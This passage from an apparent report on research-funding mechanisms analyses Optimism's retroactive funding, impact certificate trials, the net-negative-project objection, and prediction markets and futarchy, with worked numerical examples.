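Paying by metrics removes the need to persuade voters, but projects can fake the activity being measured. Suppose a funder divides $1 million among projects in proportion to transaction fees, and honest users have paid $200,000 in fees. A project with no honest users then spends $50,000 on fees for pointless transactions. It now accounts for a fifth of all fees, so it receives $200,000 and makes a profit of $150,000.

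Optimism tried to prevent this in round 4 by counting only "trusted users" in 10 of the 16 metrics. These were users whose accounts had enough history to suggest a real person. Some badgeholders thought the test excluded many genuine users, and others thought it still let in bots. It also penalized applications that create a new account for each user, because these accounts have no history. Payouts correlated most strongly with the number of trusted monthly users, which Cervone found somewhat reassuring because that number is one of the harder ones to fake. The correlation with transaction counts was much weaker.

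Even a simple yes-or-no measure had problems. Optimism let voters increase the rewards of open-source projects, and 80% of ballots did so. To decide which projects qualified, Optimism mainly checked whether their public code had an open-source license. Outside reviewers audited the 94 qualifying projects and found 20 problems, including 13 projects with conflicting licenses on some files and two that had not published all their code.

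Retroactive funding also cannot punish failure, as dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues point out in *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*. Teams can therefore gain from projects that do more harm than good on average, just as speculators can if a grant's value cannot go below zero.

### Whether the rewards changed later work

Because paying for finished work cannot change that work, it can help only if people work differently because they expect a reward, or if recipients use the money to do more. Round 4 gives some reason to doubt the first effect. About 76% of its projects had never taken part before, and 41% of the recipients who answered a survey said they had not applied earlier because they did not know the program rewarded applications. The money was probably a windfall for many of them, though it may have encouraged them to stay.

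In *What's been the impact of Retro Funding so far?*, Cervone compared projects before and after round 3. The projects had gained developers, even compared with other crypto projects that had never received this funding. But voters had chosen the funded projects for being successful, and successful projects often keep growing anyway. After five rounds, Open Source Observer acknowledged it did not yet have data showing that retroactive funding led to better results.

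The rewards affect the whole network at once, so Optimism's *Lessons in Causality* recommends methods that don't need a randomized control group. One is to compare projects just above and just below a sharp cutoff. In round 3, a researcher could compare projects that got exactly 17 votes, the minimum for funding, with those that got 16. Projects near the cutoff campaigned to cross it, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would be better than comparing all the winners with everyone else. Optimism does not seem to have published such a comparison.

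This lack of evidence contributed to the budget cut that followed the 2025 season. In July 2025, the Optimism Budget Board's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* initially proposed 87 million OP over a year, then worth about $47 million. GFX Labs, an organization that votes in Optimism's governance, replied that the program should have to show it was better than destroying the tokens, and complained of years of "whack-a-mole" with projects that exploited the rewards. The board eventually recommended at most 5 million OP for the next season, down from 16 million, and also cited poor market conditions.

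### Who pays before the reward arrives

Somebody has to cover salaries while the work is under way. That may be the workers themselves, an employer, a donor or an investor who hopes to share the reward. Suppose a project costs C and succeeds with probability p, and the reward comes t years later. If the team pays an interest rate of r and thinks the funder will keep its promise with probability q, it breaks even when the reward for success is:

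R = C(1 + r)^t / (p × q)

If a project costs $100,000 and has a 30% chance of success, and the team must wait two years for payment at 10% annual interest, the team needs a reward of about $403,000 to break even on average. That assumes it fully trusts the funder. If it thinks the funder is only 50% likely to pay, it needs about $807,000. A funder who gave ordinary grants to similar teams would spend about $333,000 per success. Paying later is worth the extra cost if teams know their own chances better than the funder does. A team with a 10% chance of success would need $1.21 million even from a funder it trusted, so a $403,000 reward should deter it unless it is overconfident. The reward would also deter good teams that cannot afford to wait.

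Once the work is finished, the funder can benefit from it without paying. It has a reason to pay only if it cares about its reputation, wants people to do more work for later rewards, or has already committed to paying. In 2021, Optimism promised to give public goods all its profits from processing transactions until a decentralized system took over the processing. It also reserved a fifth of all OP tokens, about 859 million, for retroactive rewards. In November 2024, another 800 million OP was still planned for future rounds, according to the description of Cervone's (2024) talk *Optimism Retro Funding*.

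Fourteen months later, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that the program would stop for at least a year while the organization concentrated on business customers. Members approved a separate plan to spend up to half of the network's revenue on buying back OP tokens. In June, Optimism indefinitely paused the Citizens' House, whose members had voted on the rewards (*Governance Update #12*). Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) shows that by August, Optimism had committed 81.4 million OP, or 9.5% of the reserve, to retroactive rewards since the program began, and that it forecast no new payments through April 2027.

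The other 777.6 million OP is still in the reserve, but Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) announced a coming proposal to use some or all of it for other purposes. Members have already approved such a change for 546.9 million OP once reserved for giveaways to users. Optimism's *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund* acknowledged complaints about accountability but declined to disclose the terms of individual deals, saying this would weaken Optimism's negotiating position.

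Developers who had been working toward a future round had no claim to any of this money. The value of a reward was uncertain even while the program was running. At the end of June 2025, an OP token was worth about 45% less in ether, Ethereum's currency, than its average over the previous six months. Rounds four through six also each covered a different kind of work, so a team could do useful work that no round would pay for.

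Other organizations still use the method. In September 2026, holders of the cryptocurrency Zcash began voting on 37 proposals for retroactive grants after a 30-day review (*Q3 Coinholder-Directed Retroactive Grants Program Voting Now Open!*, 2026). A funder can make its promise more believable by giving the money to an independent trustee before the work begins, along with a payment date and rules for choosing the judges. Paying sooner also leaves the funder less time to change its mind. But Optimism's monthly payments in 2025 could reward only what an application had achieved within weeks. A funder who wants to know whether a piece of research was useful may have to wait years while someone else covers the cost.

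## Impact certificates: shares in future rewards

An impact certificate lets investors cover the cost of research until a funder can tell whether it was useful. A research team sells shares in any reward its results may later earn and spends the proceeds on the work. If a funder pays for the results, the money goes to whoever holds the shares at that point. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a broad version in which anyone who does something good can issue a certificate for it, and people who use the system treat owning the certificate as equivalent to having done the deed. They should therefore pay as much for it as they would have paid to bring about the same result.

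The final buyer is the funder who buys the certificate at the end and keeps it. Final buyers judge finished work, as Optimism's badgeholders did, and leave the predicting to investors, who risk their own money.

### What a share is worth

Suppose a project has a 20% chance of earning a reward of $100,000 and will otherwise earn nothing. An investor who doesn't mind risk would pay at most 0.2 × $100,000 = $20,000 for all the shares. If R is the reward, p the chance of success, q the chance that the final buyer pays as promised, r the yearly return available elsewhere and t the wait in years, the most this investor would pay is:

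price = p × q × R / (1 + r)^t

This is the break-even formula for retroactive rewards, solved for the cost that a team can cover. Each complication lowers the price:

| Added assumption | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 20% chance of earning $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Two-year wait, 10% a year available elsewhere | $16,500 |
| 50% chance that the final buyer pays | $8,300 |
| Investors want a quarter off for the risk | $6,200 |

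A team that needs $15,000 can raise it if investors trust the final buyer to pay, but not if there is a 50% chance that the buyer won't, even though the research is the same in both cases.

An investor with small stakes in fifty unrelated projects has little reason to demand a discount for the risk of each one. Doubt about the final buyer is harder to spread, because a single buyer who changes priorities can make all fifty stakes worthless. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that the buyer pays for this doubt, because investors want compensation for not knowing the buyer's preferences, even though the buyer already knows them. If there were many buyers with different tastes, investors could back the projects they thought were good.

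### Whose opinion sets the price

Suppose the certificate has 100 shares that each pay $1,000 if the project succeeds. X puts the chance of success at 10%, Y at 20% and Z at 40%, so they would pay up to $100, $200 and $400 per share. If Z has only $10,000 and Y has plenty of money, Z buys 50 shares at $200, Y buys the other 50, and the team raises $20,000. If several rich investors agree with Z, they bid the price up to $400 and the team raises $40,000.

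X has no effect on either price, and wouldn't even if X decided that the project was hopeless, because a pessimist can only decline to buy. The price therefore reflects the views of the most optimistic people with money to invest. One enthusiast can get a project funded, as in the S-process, but here the enthusiast loses money when wrong, and people with poor judgment eventually run out of money.

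The final sale also goes to the highest bidder. In a discussion below *Impact Purchase*, a report on an early trial, Christiano acknowledged that this is the wrong way to value a good deed, because it ignores what the deed was worth to everyone else. If a dataset is worth $1,000 to each of 100 laboratories, no laboratory would pay more than $1,000 for the certificate. Its price would reach $100,000 only if a philanthropist cared about all 100 laboratories. Quadratic funding was meant to add up these separate benefits.

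Certificates can save a funder money if investors are better than the funder at picking projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares a funder who picks winners a quarter of the time with an investor who picks them half the time. If each project costs $1 million, the funder spends an average of $4 million in grants per success, and the investor spends $2 million. Any certificate price between those figures leaves both better off. But if everyone can see that a $1 million project will do $5 million of good, the funder may pay up to $5 million for the certificate when it could have made a $1 million grant. The extra money goes to the founder or to whichever investor was quickest. A funder should therefore make ordinary grants to the projects it can judge and use certificates for the rest.

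### The 2015 impact purchase

The first trial had final buyers but no investors. In *$10k of experimental EA funding*, Christiano and Katja Grace offered to buy shares in good work that people had already done. According to The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015), they received eight submissions and bought shares in two. They paid $600 for half of a blog post by Ben Kuhn on whether donation matching works, and $400 for 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organizing parties for readers of a Harry Potter fan fiction.

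They valued both by the donations to effective altruist causes each would stimulate. For the parties, they multiplied 1,300 guests by a guess of $15 each and gave Habryka a quarter of the credit, which came to about $5,000. They wrote that it was hard to evaluate projects fast enough to be worth it when they were spending so little. They declined to evaluate three of the eight projects, mainly because they couldn't separate one person's contribution from everyone else's.

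In the second round, Christiano and Grace received twelve submissions and made one purchase. They paid $1,000 for a seventieth of the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne, which valued the whole at $70,000. In the third round they bought another seventieth at a price that implied a value of $119,000, while Owen Cotton-Barratt paid $200 for 0.4%, which implied $50,000. A market with more trading would have narrowed that gap. By the time Christiano and Grace announced the *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* (2015), they had spent half of their $10,000 and cut the application to a one-sentence description, an optional link and a price.

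### The forecasting mini-grants

Alexander and Manifold Markets, a prediction market company, added investors in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* promised to pay up to $20,000 for certificates in forecasting projects after about six months, divided in proportion to their judged value. A lawyer had told Alexander that certificates counted as unregistered securities, so he admitted only accredited investors, roughly those with incomes above $200,000 or wealth above $1 million. Investors put in a total of $33,220, although he had warned that they would lose money on average if the total exceeded $20,000.

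Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* reports the outcomes for the 18 projects that found investors. Five judges valued each project, and the median valuations totaled $21,125. Only one project had made its investors a profit. Alexander and Manifold's Austin Chen then raised their offers for two others they especially liked, bringing the total to $31,125.

| Project | Value implied by investors' price | Final value |
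|---|---|---|
| Rationality classes at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament | about $5,000 | $9,200 |
| Manifolio, a tool for sizing bets | about $5,300 | $9,200 |
| A paper on forecasting long-run effects | about $3,000 | $2,000 |

A fifth project was worth $1,000, and the remaining 13 were worth about $2,200 in total. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio had kept about a quarter of their shares, so outside investors recovered at most about $26,800, 20% less than they had paid. The profits on those two projects also depended on buyers choosing to pay more than the judges' median, which no investor could have relied on.

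Alexander gave the trial four out of ten, mainly because the investors had backed projects the judges didn't want. The largest investment, $8,000, went to subsidies for real-money prediction markets, and the judges saw little point in them. Chen, who gave the trial a six, replied that a relative of the founder had supplied $7,400 of the $8,000. Excluding that, investors had spent about $26,000, which he thought reasonable for the results.

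The Base Rate Times, a news site, got no funding because its founder insisted on a valuation of $20,000. He built it anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000. An ordinary grantmaker could have offered to cover his costs.

The judging was rough too. Chen, one of the judges, wrote in *Austin's Scores* that someone could persuade him to double or halve any of his figures. He also noticed that a project's cost influenced him more than its achievements. If final buyers generally do this, certificates lose much of their purpose, since investors need a few very large rewards to make up for their failures. Chen also invested in Manifolio, helped pay for its certificate, and stood to benefit from it, since the tool is for bets on his own company's site.

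One investor rated the trial nine out of ten even though his $2,000 had shrunk to $1,489. He had wanted to give the money to charity anyway, and he had paid no attention to how much others were investing. His attitude helps explain why investors put in $33,220 for a $20,000 prize. It also means that the prices were partly donations, which makes them a less reliable measure of what investors expected the buyers to pay.

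### Hypercerts

The $1,000 project was Devansh Mehta's attempt to create a market for investigative journalism in India using Hypercerts, which are impact certificates recorded on a blockchain, where anyone can look up who holds each share. Buyers still have to check for themselves that a team isn't selling the same work twice under different descriptions, for example once as a charity fundraiser and once as an event at a trade fair, because a blockchain cannot prevent this.

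Four judges gave the project low values, partly because it was unfinished and partly because they were unsure what it was. The fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, valued it at $50,000 because he saw a 5% to 10% chance that it would be worth over $1 million. He was impressed that, as far as he could tell, Mehta had ensured that each project had only one certificate, but he conceded that few funders had joined. As in Optimism's third round, the median did not reflect how strongly one judge felt. Alexander thought he had failed Mehta, because certificates were supposed to spare funders from predicting and he was still having to predict. He let Mehta and his main investor choose between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded.

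### Later markets on Manifund

Manifund, which grew out of this trial, put $45,000 into 34 certificates in 2023 and $2.01 million into 54 ordinary grants. Manifund considered the final buyer the hardest participant to recruit, because most donors don't see why they should pay for work that is already done. It also offered certificates to entrants in an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes, so they could sell part of any winnings in advance. Five essays got certificates, and none won.

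The Manifold Community Fund, which began that December, paid for projects useful to Manifold's users. About 20 projects applied. Manifund planned three monthly prize rounds of about $10,000 each instead of a single round at the end, so that investors and founders would learn sooner what the buyers valued.

The market attached to Alexander's 2024 grants program, ACX Grants, was more ambitious. He made direct grants to the proposals he liked and let the others look for investors, which kept the obvious bargains out of the market. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* page lists 40 active projects. Investors could give their winnings only to charity, so Manifund no longer had to turn away those who weren't accredited. Five possible final buyers expressed interest, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the next round of ACX Grants.

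These buyers were supposed to pay what they would have granted in advance, divided by the chance of success they would have assigned. If a buyer would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it would pay $40,000 for a successful one. This rule still lets buyers get bargains, but a commenter on Manifund's announcement pointed out that it sets no price for projects the buyer would have declined to fund. Suppose a project costs $10 and the funder sees a 1% chance that it will produce $100 of value. The funder would have refused a grant, so if the project succeeds, there is no grant amount to divide by 1%. Yet certificates are meant to find projects that investors judge better than funders do. The only reply was that each buyer might handle such cases differently.

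Settlement was due about a year later. Final payouts are hard to find for either this market or the Manifold Community Fund, so it is unclear whether having several buyers helped.

### Chen's assessment in 2026

In 2026 Austin Chen proposed a session on impact markets at a conference where Christiano, Alexander and Habryka were among the speakers, but nobody signed up. He wrote that Manifund's plan to prove the idea through small trials had not worked. Few people can evaluate a project the way a startup investor would, and coordinating founders, investors and buyers takes too much effort when only a few thousand dollars are at stake.

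He now thinks founders can get much of the benefit by starting an ordinary company or a public benefit corporation, which is a company with a stated social purpose. A small funder could buy shares early, and a large funder could later pay the company a prize for good work, or invest at a higher price and let the early shareholders sell. Company law already covers who owns what and how to divide a payment, which people had to work out from scratch for certificates. But a safety research company without customers still needs a large funder willing to pay for past results, and Manifund had found that kind of funder the hardest to recruit.

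Chen still considers impact markets the best known way to coordinate philanthropy at scale. He argues that markets already coordinate trillions of dollars in technology, that a large amount of AI wealth is about to enter philanthropy, and that language models can reduce the work of pricing unusual assets. Another reason is that much of the best AI safety work happens in nonprofits, which cannot sell shares. Manifund plans to start with demonstrations using pretend money and publish its valuations, hoping that donors come to trust them.

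With larger sums, overhead would take up a smaller share of the funding, since explaining the system and writing the contracts cost about the same for a $5,000 project as for a $5 million one. Larger sums would not shorten the wait for results, however. A larger market would also attract more investors who care only about profit, which would make the main objection to certificates more serious.

### Why harmful projects can attract investors

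*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, by Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt, sets out the objection. It has four steps:

1. An investor can lose only the purchase price. The certificate of a project that caused a disaster is worth nothing, the same as that of a project that achieved nothing.
2. Final buyers pay for good results once they have seen them.
3. A profit-seeking investor therefore considers how likely success is and how much it would pay, and ignores how bad failure would be.
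4. A project can thus raise money even if everyone expects it to do more harm than good.

Alexander illustrates this with a $1 million project that would rid Senegal of malaria, a benefit worth $5 million. The project also has a 25% chance of giving people cancer, which would do $100 million of harm. On average it does about $20 million of harm, but an investor would still expect to collect 0.75 × $5 million = $3.75 million, nearly four times the outlay.

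Short selling, which means betting that a price will fall, would not correct this. A commenter on their post gave the example of a harmful project with a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificate would be worth $1 million. If the project turns out badly, the certificate is worth nothing, but its owner doesn't have to pay for the harm. A price of $100,000 is therefore an accurate forecast of what buyers will pay on average, and anyone who bets on a lower price loses money on average.

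The unilateralist's curse is a milder form of this problem, because the funder who misjudges a project at least wants to avoid harm. Chen's alternative does not remove the incentive, because the value of company shares also cannot fall below zero. The danger is greatest in fields where accidents can do enormous harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt mention dangerous experiments in virology and machine learning, and work that intensifies competition among AI companies.

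### Attempts to keep the money away from them

Under one proposed safeguard, called attributed impact, final buyers pay no more than a project seemed to be worth at the outset. The malaria project had a negative expected value, so its investors would get nothing even if it succeeded. But the buyer has to estimate the original risk after seeing the project succeed. If hindsight reduces that estimate from 25% to 2%, the project appears to have been worth $5 million − $2 million = $3 million. An investor who foresees this expects to receive 0.75 × $3 million = $2.25 million and still funds the project.

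Taken literally, the cap also hurts harmless projects. A project with a 20% chance of producing $100,000 in value has an expected value of $20,000 at the outset. If the buyer pays at most $20,000, and only after a success, the certificate is worth at most $4,000 to an investor, and a worthwhile project that costs $10,000 goes unfunded. A better rule would use the original expected value only as a test and pay the full value of projects that pass. The buyer would still have to estimate possible harms, which brings back some of the prediction that certificates were meant to avoid.

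Another reply relies on final buyers to refuse harmful projects. Denis Drescher, answering for the team behind an early marketplace, doubted that many investors would put significant money into something the major buyers had said they would reject. This works well with one careful buyer. If that buyer has a 10% chance of mistakenly paying for the malaria project, an investor expects $375,000 and doesn't fund it. With three such buyers who decide independently, the chance that at least one would pay is 27%, and the investor expects just over $1 million, enough to make funding the project worthwhile. With ten, the investor expects about $2.4 million. Investors want many buyers so that they don't depend on one, but each additional buyer makes screening less reliable. Screening is also weaker against cheap projects. If this one cost $100,000, a single buyer with a 10% error rate would be enough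 to make it worth funding.

Drescher also argued that anyone with money and a following can already reward dangerous work, and that long-running prize contests don't routinely cause catastrophes. This is somewhat reassuring, but a prize without a market doesn't help a team raise money beforehand, and the certificate trials so far have mostly involved classes, podcasts, betting tools and similar projects that were unlikely to do much damage.

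Several commenters suggested making investors pay for harm. A founder could post collateral and forfeit it if the project turned out badly, but it would take about $11 million in collateral to cancel the malaria project's expected profit of $2.75 million, and few honest founders could post that much. Compulsory insurance would spread the cost. An insurer that had to cover the full $100 million would charge at least $25 million, so nobody would fund the project. But the market would need a trusted body to measure the harm and insurers able to pay for it, and no insurer could pay for the worst accidents in virology or AI.

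The simplest safeguard is to exclude risky work. Drescher's team ran its marketplace on its own server and could delete certificates, cap their value or shut the marketplace down. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were most worried about decentralized markets, where nobody has that power. They also objected to certificates for recruiting new final buyers, because people could then profit by bringing in careless ones. Excluding risky work is easy for a market in forecasting tools but would be harder for an AI safety funder, because much of the research it wants to buy is in fields where a mistake could be very harmful.

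## Prediction markets that choose which research to fund

Prediction markets let people bet against a project as well as for it. With impact certificates, someone who thinks a project is hopeless can only decline to buy, so the optimists set the price. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, such as a project meeting its goal, and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 30%.

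### How a price combines beliefs

Suppose X, Y and Z have $1,000 each and put project B's chance of success at 20%, 40% and 90%. If they all size their bets to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run, and don't change their minds when they see the market price, the price settles at the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each has. Since they have equal amounts, the price is (20 + 40 + 90) / 3 = 50%.

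If B succeeds, X ends up with $400, Y with $800 and Z with $1,800, so Z has 60% of the influence over the next price. If B fails, Z is left with $200. The Survival and Flourishing Fund resizes its speculators' budgets in a similar way, but it relies on a panel to judge who was right, whereas a prediction market pays out according to what happened. People who start with more money still have more influence, even if they know very little.

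Traders who bet only against each other can't all profit, so people with useful information may not bother to trade. A funder can attract them by subsidizing an automatic market maker, a program that always offers to trade. In the version that uses logarithms, a trader who moves the price from p to q earns:

- b × ln(q/p) if the event happens
- b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't

The funder chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. Traders expect to earn the most by moving the price to match their beliefs. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) explain in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that such a rule avoids paying twice for the same information, because it pays each trader only for improving on the previous forecast. If the price starts at 50%, the funder can lose at most b × ln 2, or about 0.69b, however many people trade.

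### Paying for answers

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, proposed using such bets to fund research. He complained that academic institutions reward scientists for being popular rather than right. In his alternative, scientists would bet on open scientific questions, and funders would choose the questions but not the people or methods.

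A subsidized market could pay for research without anyone having to read a grant proposal. Suppose a funder sets b at $100,000 for a question whose price is 50%, and a laboratory can run an experiment that would justify moving the price to either 90% or 10%. If the laboratory runs the experiment and trades on the result before publishing it, it will earn about $36,800 on average, so the experiment is worth running if it costs less than that. An experiment that settled the question completely would earn about $69,300, the whole subsidy.

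But the laboratory has to pay for the experiment first, and if it moves the price to 90% and turns out to be wrong, it loses $161,000. Like retroactive funding, the scheme favors people who can afford to wait for their money and risk losing it. It also needs a question that somebody can state in advance and eventually settle, so there is no market for research that opens up a new question.

### Betting on reviewers and replications

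Other researchers have tried markets on events that come sooner, such as a review panel's verdict. The United Kingdom periodically rates its universities' research in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which helps determine their public funding. Critics called the 2014 exercise expensive and bureaucratic. In *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran a market on the 2014 results for 33 chemistry departments to see whether trading would provide similar information.

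Jisc's *Prediction markets pilot* (2022) describes six later markets at three universities, in which academics bet on the ratings of 170 pieces of their own departments' research. The REF publishes the spread of ratings for each department but not the rating of each paper, so its results can't be used directly to settle bets on individual papers. Even a perfect market of this kind would only reproduce the panel's opinion, including its mistakes, at lower cost. Speculation grants have the same limitation.

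Markets on whether a published experiment will replicate are settled by the result when researchers repeat it, instead of by an opinion. Across four projects with 103 replications, market prices predicted the right outcome 73% of the time, compared with 71% for a survey of the participants. SCORE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, later used markets and surveys to forecast whether 3,000 claims from the social and behavioral sciences would replicate. Researchers could repeat only a small fraction of those studies, so most of the forecasts were never tested.

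Replications are easier for traders to predict than the new experiments that research funders usually pay for, because traders can look at the original study's sample size and statistical strength. In another DARPA program, 39 people traded on whether new experiments would support 22 hypotheses, and neither the market nor a survey predicted the results well, though this was a single small trial.

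### Letting prices award the grants

Hanson's best-known proposal, futarchy, would use market prices to make decisions. It relies on conditional markets, in which bets count only if a stated decision is taken and are refunded otherwise. In notes from a conversation with him, Open Philanthropy (2014) gives the example of an aid organization with several projects competing for money. The organization would open a market on how much each project would reduce deaths if funded, and then fund the one with the largest forecast reduction.

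This has a flaw that remains even if the traders are honest and well informed. A price conditional on funding reflects what the grant would do, but it also reflects what the decision to fund would reveal. Suppose half of all proposals have a sound plan, and the chances of success are:

| | With a grant | Without a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | 80% | 70% |
| Unsound plan | 20% | 10% |

The grant adds 10 percentage points either way. The funder's staff call the applicants' references and fund 90% of the sound plans and 10% of the unsound ones. Traders haven't heard the references, but they know that the staff will. For a typical proposal, the prices are:

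- if funded: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%
- if not funded: 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10% = 16%

The gap is 58 points, almost six times the grant's real effect. Both prices are accurate forecasts, but neither gives the chance of success for a proposal whose references nobody has checked. If the funder saw the 74% and skipped the references, the project would have only a 50% chance of success, and a rival known to have a 60% chance would be a better choice.

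### The 2025 debate

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this argument in 2015. The argument attracted more attention ten years later, when the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. In Dynomight's example, a market chooses which of two coins to toss. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. When trading ends, someone tosses the coin whose contracts have the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin.

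A is the better choice, but B's contract can be worth more. If traders discover before the market closes that B always lands heads, the contract's price rises, the coin is tossed and the contract pays $1. If they discover that B always lands tails, the price falls and everyone who bet on B gets a refund. Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can fix this if the market cancels bets whenever the final price is too low, because the formula can't distinguish between traders who agree about what will happen if the bets count but disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

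Bolton Bailey then ran the example on Manifold, the play-money prediction site, with B's true nature to be revealed 24 hours before trading closed. Traders bid B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in Manifold's newsletter. The article compares the problem to gerrymandering, which is a reason to design elections carefully rather than abandon them.

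Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that it would be a mistake to rely on such prices. He said the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then comes out, and someone makes the decision afterward. By the time Bailey's market closed, traders knew what B was and the prices were right. Dynomight had therefore proposed a version in which the closing time is also random. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that B's nature comes out, so either is equally likely to happen first. The fair price U for B is then:

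U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U)

This gives about 74 cents, so if the market closes first, it chooses the worse coin. To avoid this, Hanson proposed opening a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: coin A, coin B or wait. He also recommended announcing the decision time shortly beforehand and letting people with inside information trade.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different funders. If a funder commits to following the prices at a set time and has no private information, little of the bias remains. But most funders would want to treat prices as advice and would keep learning things until they signed the grant agreement, so their prices would have the bias that Dynomight describes. Letting staff trade would bring their knowledge into the price, but staff who also make the funding decision could choose whichever option makes their bets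 pay off.

### Deciding at random

A more reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. In Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 through 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker can choose freely, including by following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and the decision-maker tosses a coin to decide. The result of the toss doesn't depend on anybody's references, so the prices in the funding example become 50% with a grant and 40% without, which gives the correct effect of 10 percentage points.

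Since bets now count only 5% of the time, the stakes and winnings have to be 20 times larger to give traders the same incentive. A trader who thinks a 50-cent contract is worth 60 cents normally expects to gain 10 cents. With the larger stakes, the trader puts up $10 for a contract that pays $20 and expects to gain 0.05 × (0.6 × $20 − $10), which is still 10 cents.

Wang and Pfeiffer describe a version without refunds, in which even decisions that follow the market's prices can settle bets. Each option has some chance φ of being selected, and its contract pays 1/φ dollars if it is selected and succeeds. If a selected option succeeds with probability p, the contract's expected value is φ × p × 1/φ = p dollars, whatever φ is. For example, if the funder gives the market's favorite a 95% chance of selection and a rival 5%, a contract on the favorite pays about $1.05 if the favorite is selected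 and succeeds, while a contract on the rival pays $20 if the rival is selected and succeeds.

Random decisions can be expensive. Dynomight suggests taking 100 proposals for large trials, funding 5% of them at random and then using market prices to pick another 10%. If all the trials cost the same, a third of the budget goes to random picks. Making one random draw for a whole funding round would reduce that share to 5% on average, but about one round in 20 would be entirely random.

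The funder must also be ready to pay out much more. A subsidy that could normally lose at most $6,900 could lose $139,000 if payoffs were multiplied by 20. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) lists this as a drawback, along with the poor choices and the high variance. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes making decisions at random only 0.1% of the time. A $10,000 subsidy would then have to become $10 million, but the post predicts an insurer would take on that risk for $10,010. Alternatively, a funder could run 1,000 markets and let only one count. Commenters replied that traders would want more than 1,000 times the payoff for such a small chance of being paid, and could earn about 5% on the money elsewhere.

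Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* proposes a cheaper method, which is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise be accepted. A commenter asked whether the bets would have to depend specifically on a random rejection, and the funding example suggests that they would. If bets on "not funded" cover every rejected project, the random rejections raise that price only from 16% to about 18%. If a separate market covers only the random rejections, its price is 64%, because those projects had already passed the staff's checks. The difference between that price and the 74% for funded projects is the correct 10 points. The funder never has to pay for a project it thinks is bad, but it learns only about projects like the ones it approves.

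Randomness may be unnecessary in some cases. In computer simulations, *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) found that artificial traders mostly learned to make similar reports when the market simply chose the best option. One trader learned to understate some forecasts, but later traders with the same information could profit by correcting them.

### Optimism and Uniswap

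Optimism tested futarchy on 22 projects in the spring of 2025. Traders used play money to predict how much each project would increase the total value of users' deposits on Optimism's family of networks over 84 days if it received 100,000 OP tokens. The five projects with the highest average prices over the final 24 hours won grants. Optimism's Grants Council separately chose five projects from the same list.

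According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people made 5,898 trades, after the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The market and the council each picked five projects, two of which were the same. Deposits in the market's other three picks grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's other three. That lead came mainly from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind fifth place. The market also picked the worst performer of the projects either side chose.

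The traders were much worse at predicting amounts. They expected the five winners to add about $239 million in deposits, but the winners added about $31 million. They predicted $59 million for their top choice, Rocket Pool, which added nothing by the official measure, apparently because people had misunderstood which deposits counted. Optimism suggested that play money gave traders no reason to avoid inflated predictions, and that some may have been trying to win grants for particular projects.

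It is also unclear whether the council is a fair comparison. One member objected that the council had little more than a list of names and left some voting slots blank. The member suggested comparing the market with random choices instead. Optimism replied that the council had been free to collect its usual information.

The market had a better record of finding projects that would grow than of finding projects that grants would help. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and below the cutoff, where the fifth- and sixth-ranked projects had almost identical prices. The grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth. With only five funded projects, they could easily have missed a real effect.

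The Uniswap Foundation, which supports the Uniswap cryptocurrency exchange, followed with a real-money version that July. *Conditional Funding Markets Launch for Unichain Lending Protocols* (Geer, 2025) describes two rounds for lending services on the foundation's network, Unichain. The first offered one grant of $100,000, and the second offered two of $400,000. The foundation set aside another $100,000 to subsidize trading and forecasting (*Lending Protocol Growth Grant distributed via CFMs*). Morpho won the first grant, and the Uniswap Foundation (2025) later credited it with $207 million in additional deposits, measured as a 30-day average, although forecasters had traded only $70,000.

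That round rewarded whichever service traders expected to attract the most deposits, so a service that would have grown anyway could beat one that needed the money. To estimate the grant's effect, the foundation would also have needed a market on the deposits each service would attract without the grant. A research funder would face the same problem with an established laboratory that will publish good papers regardless of who funds it.

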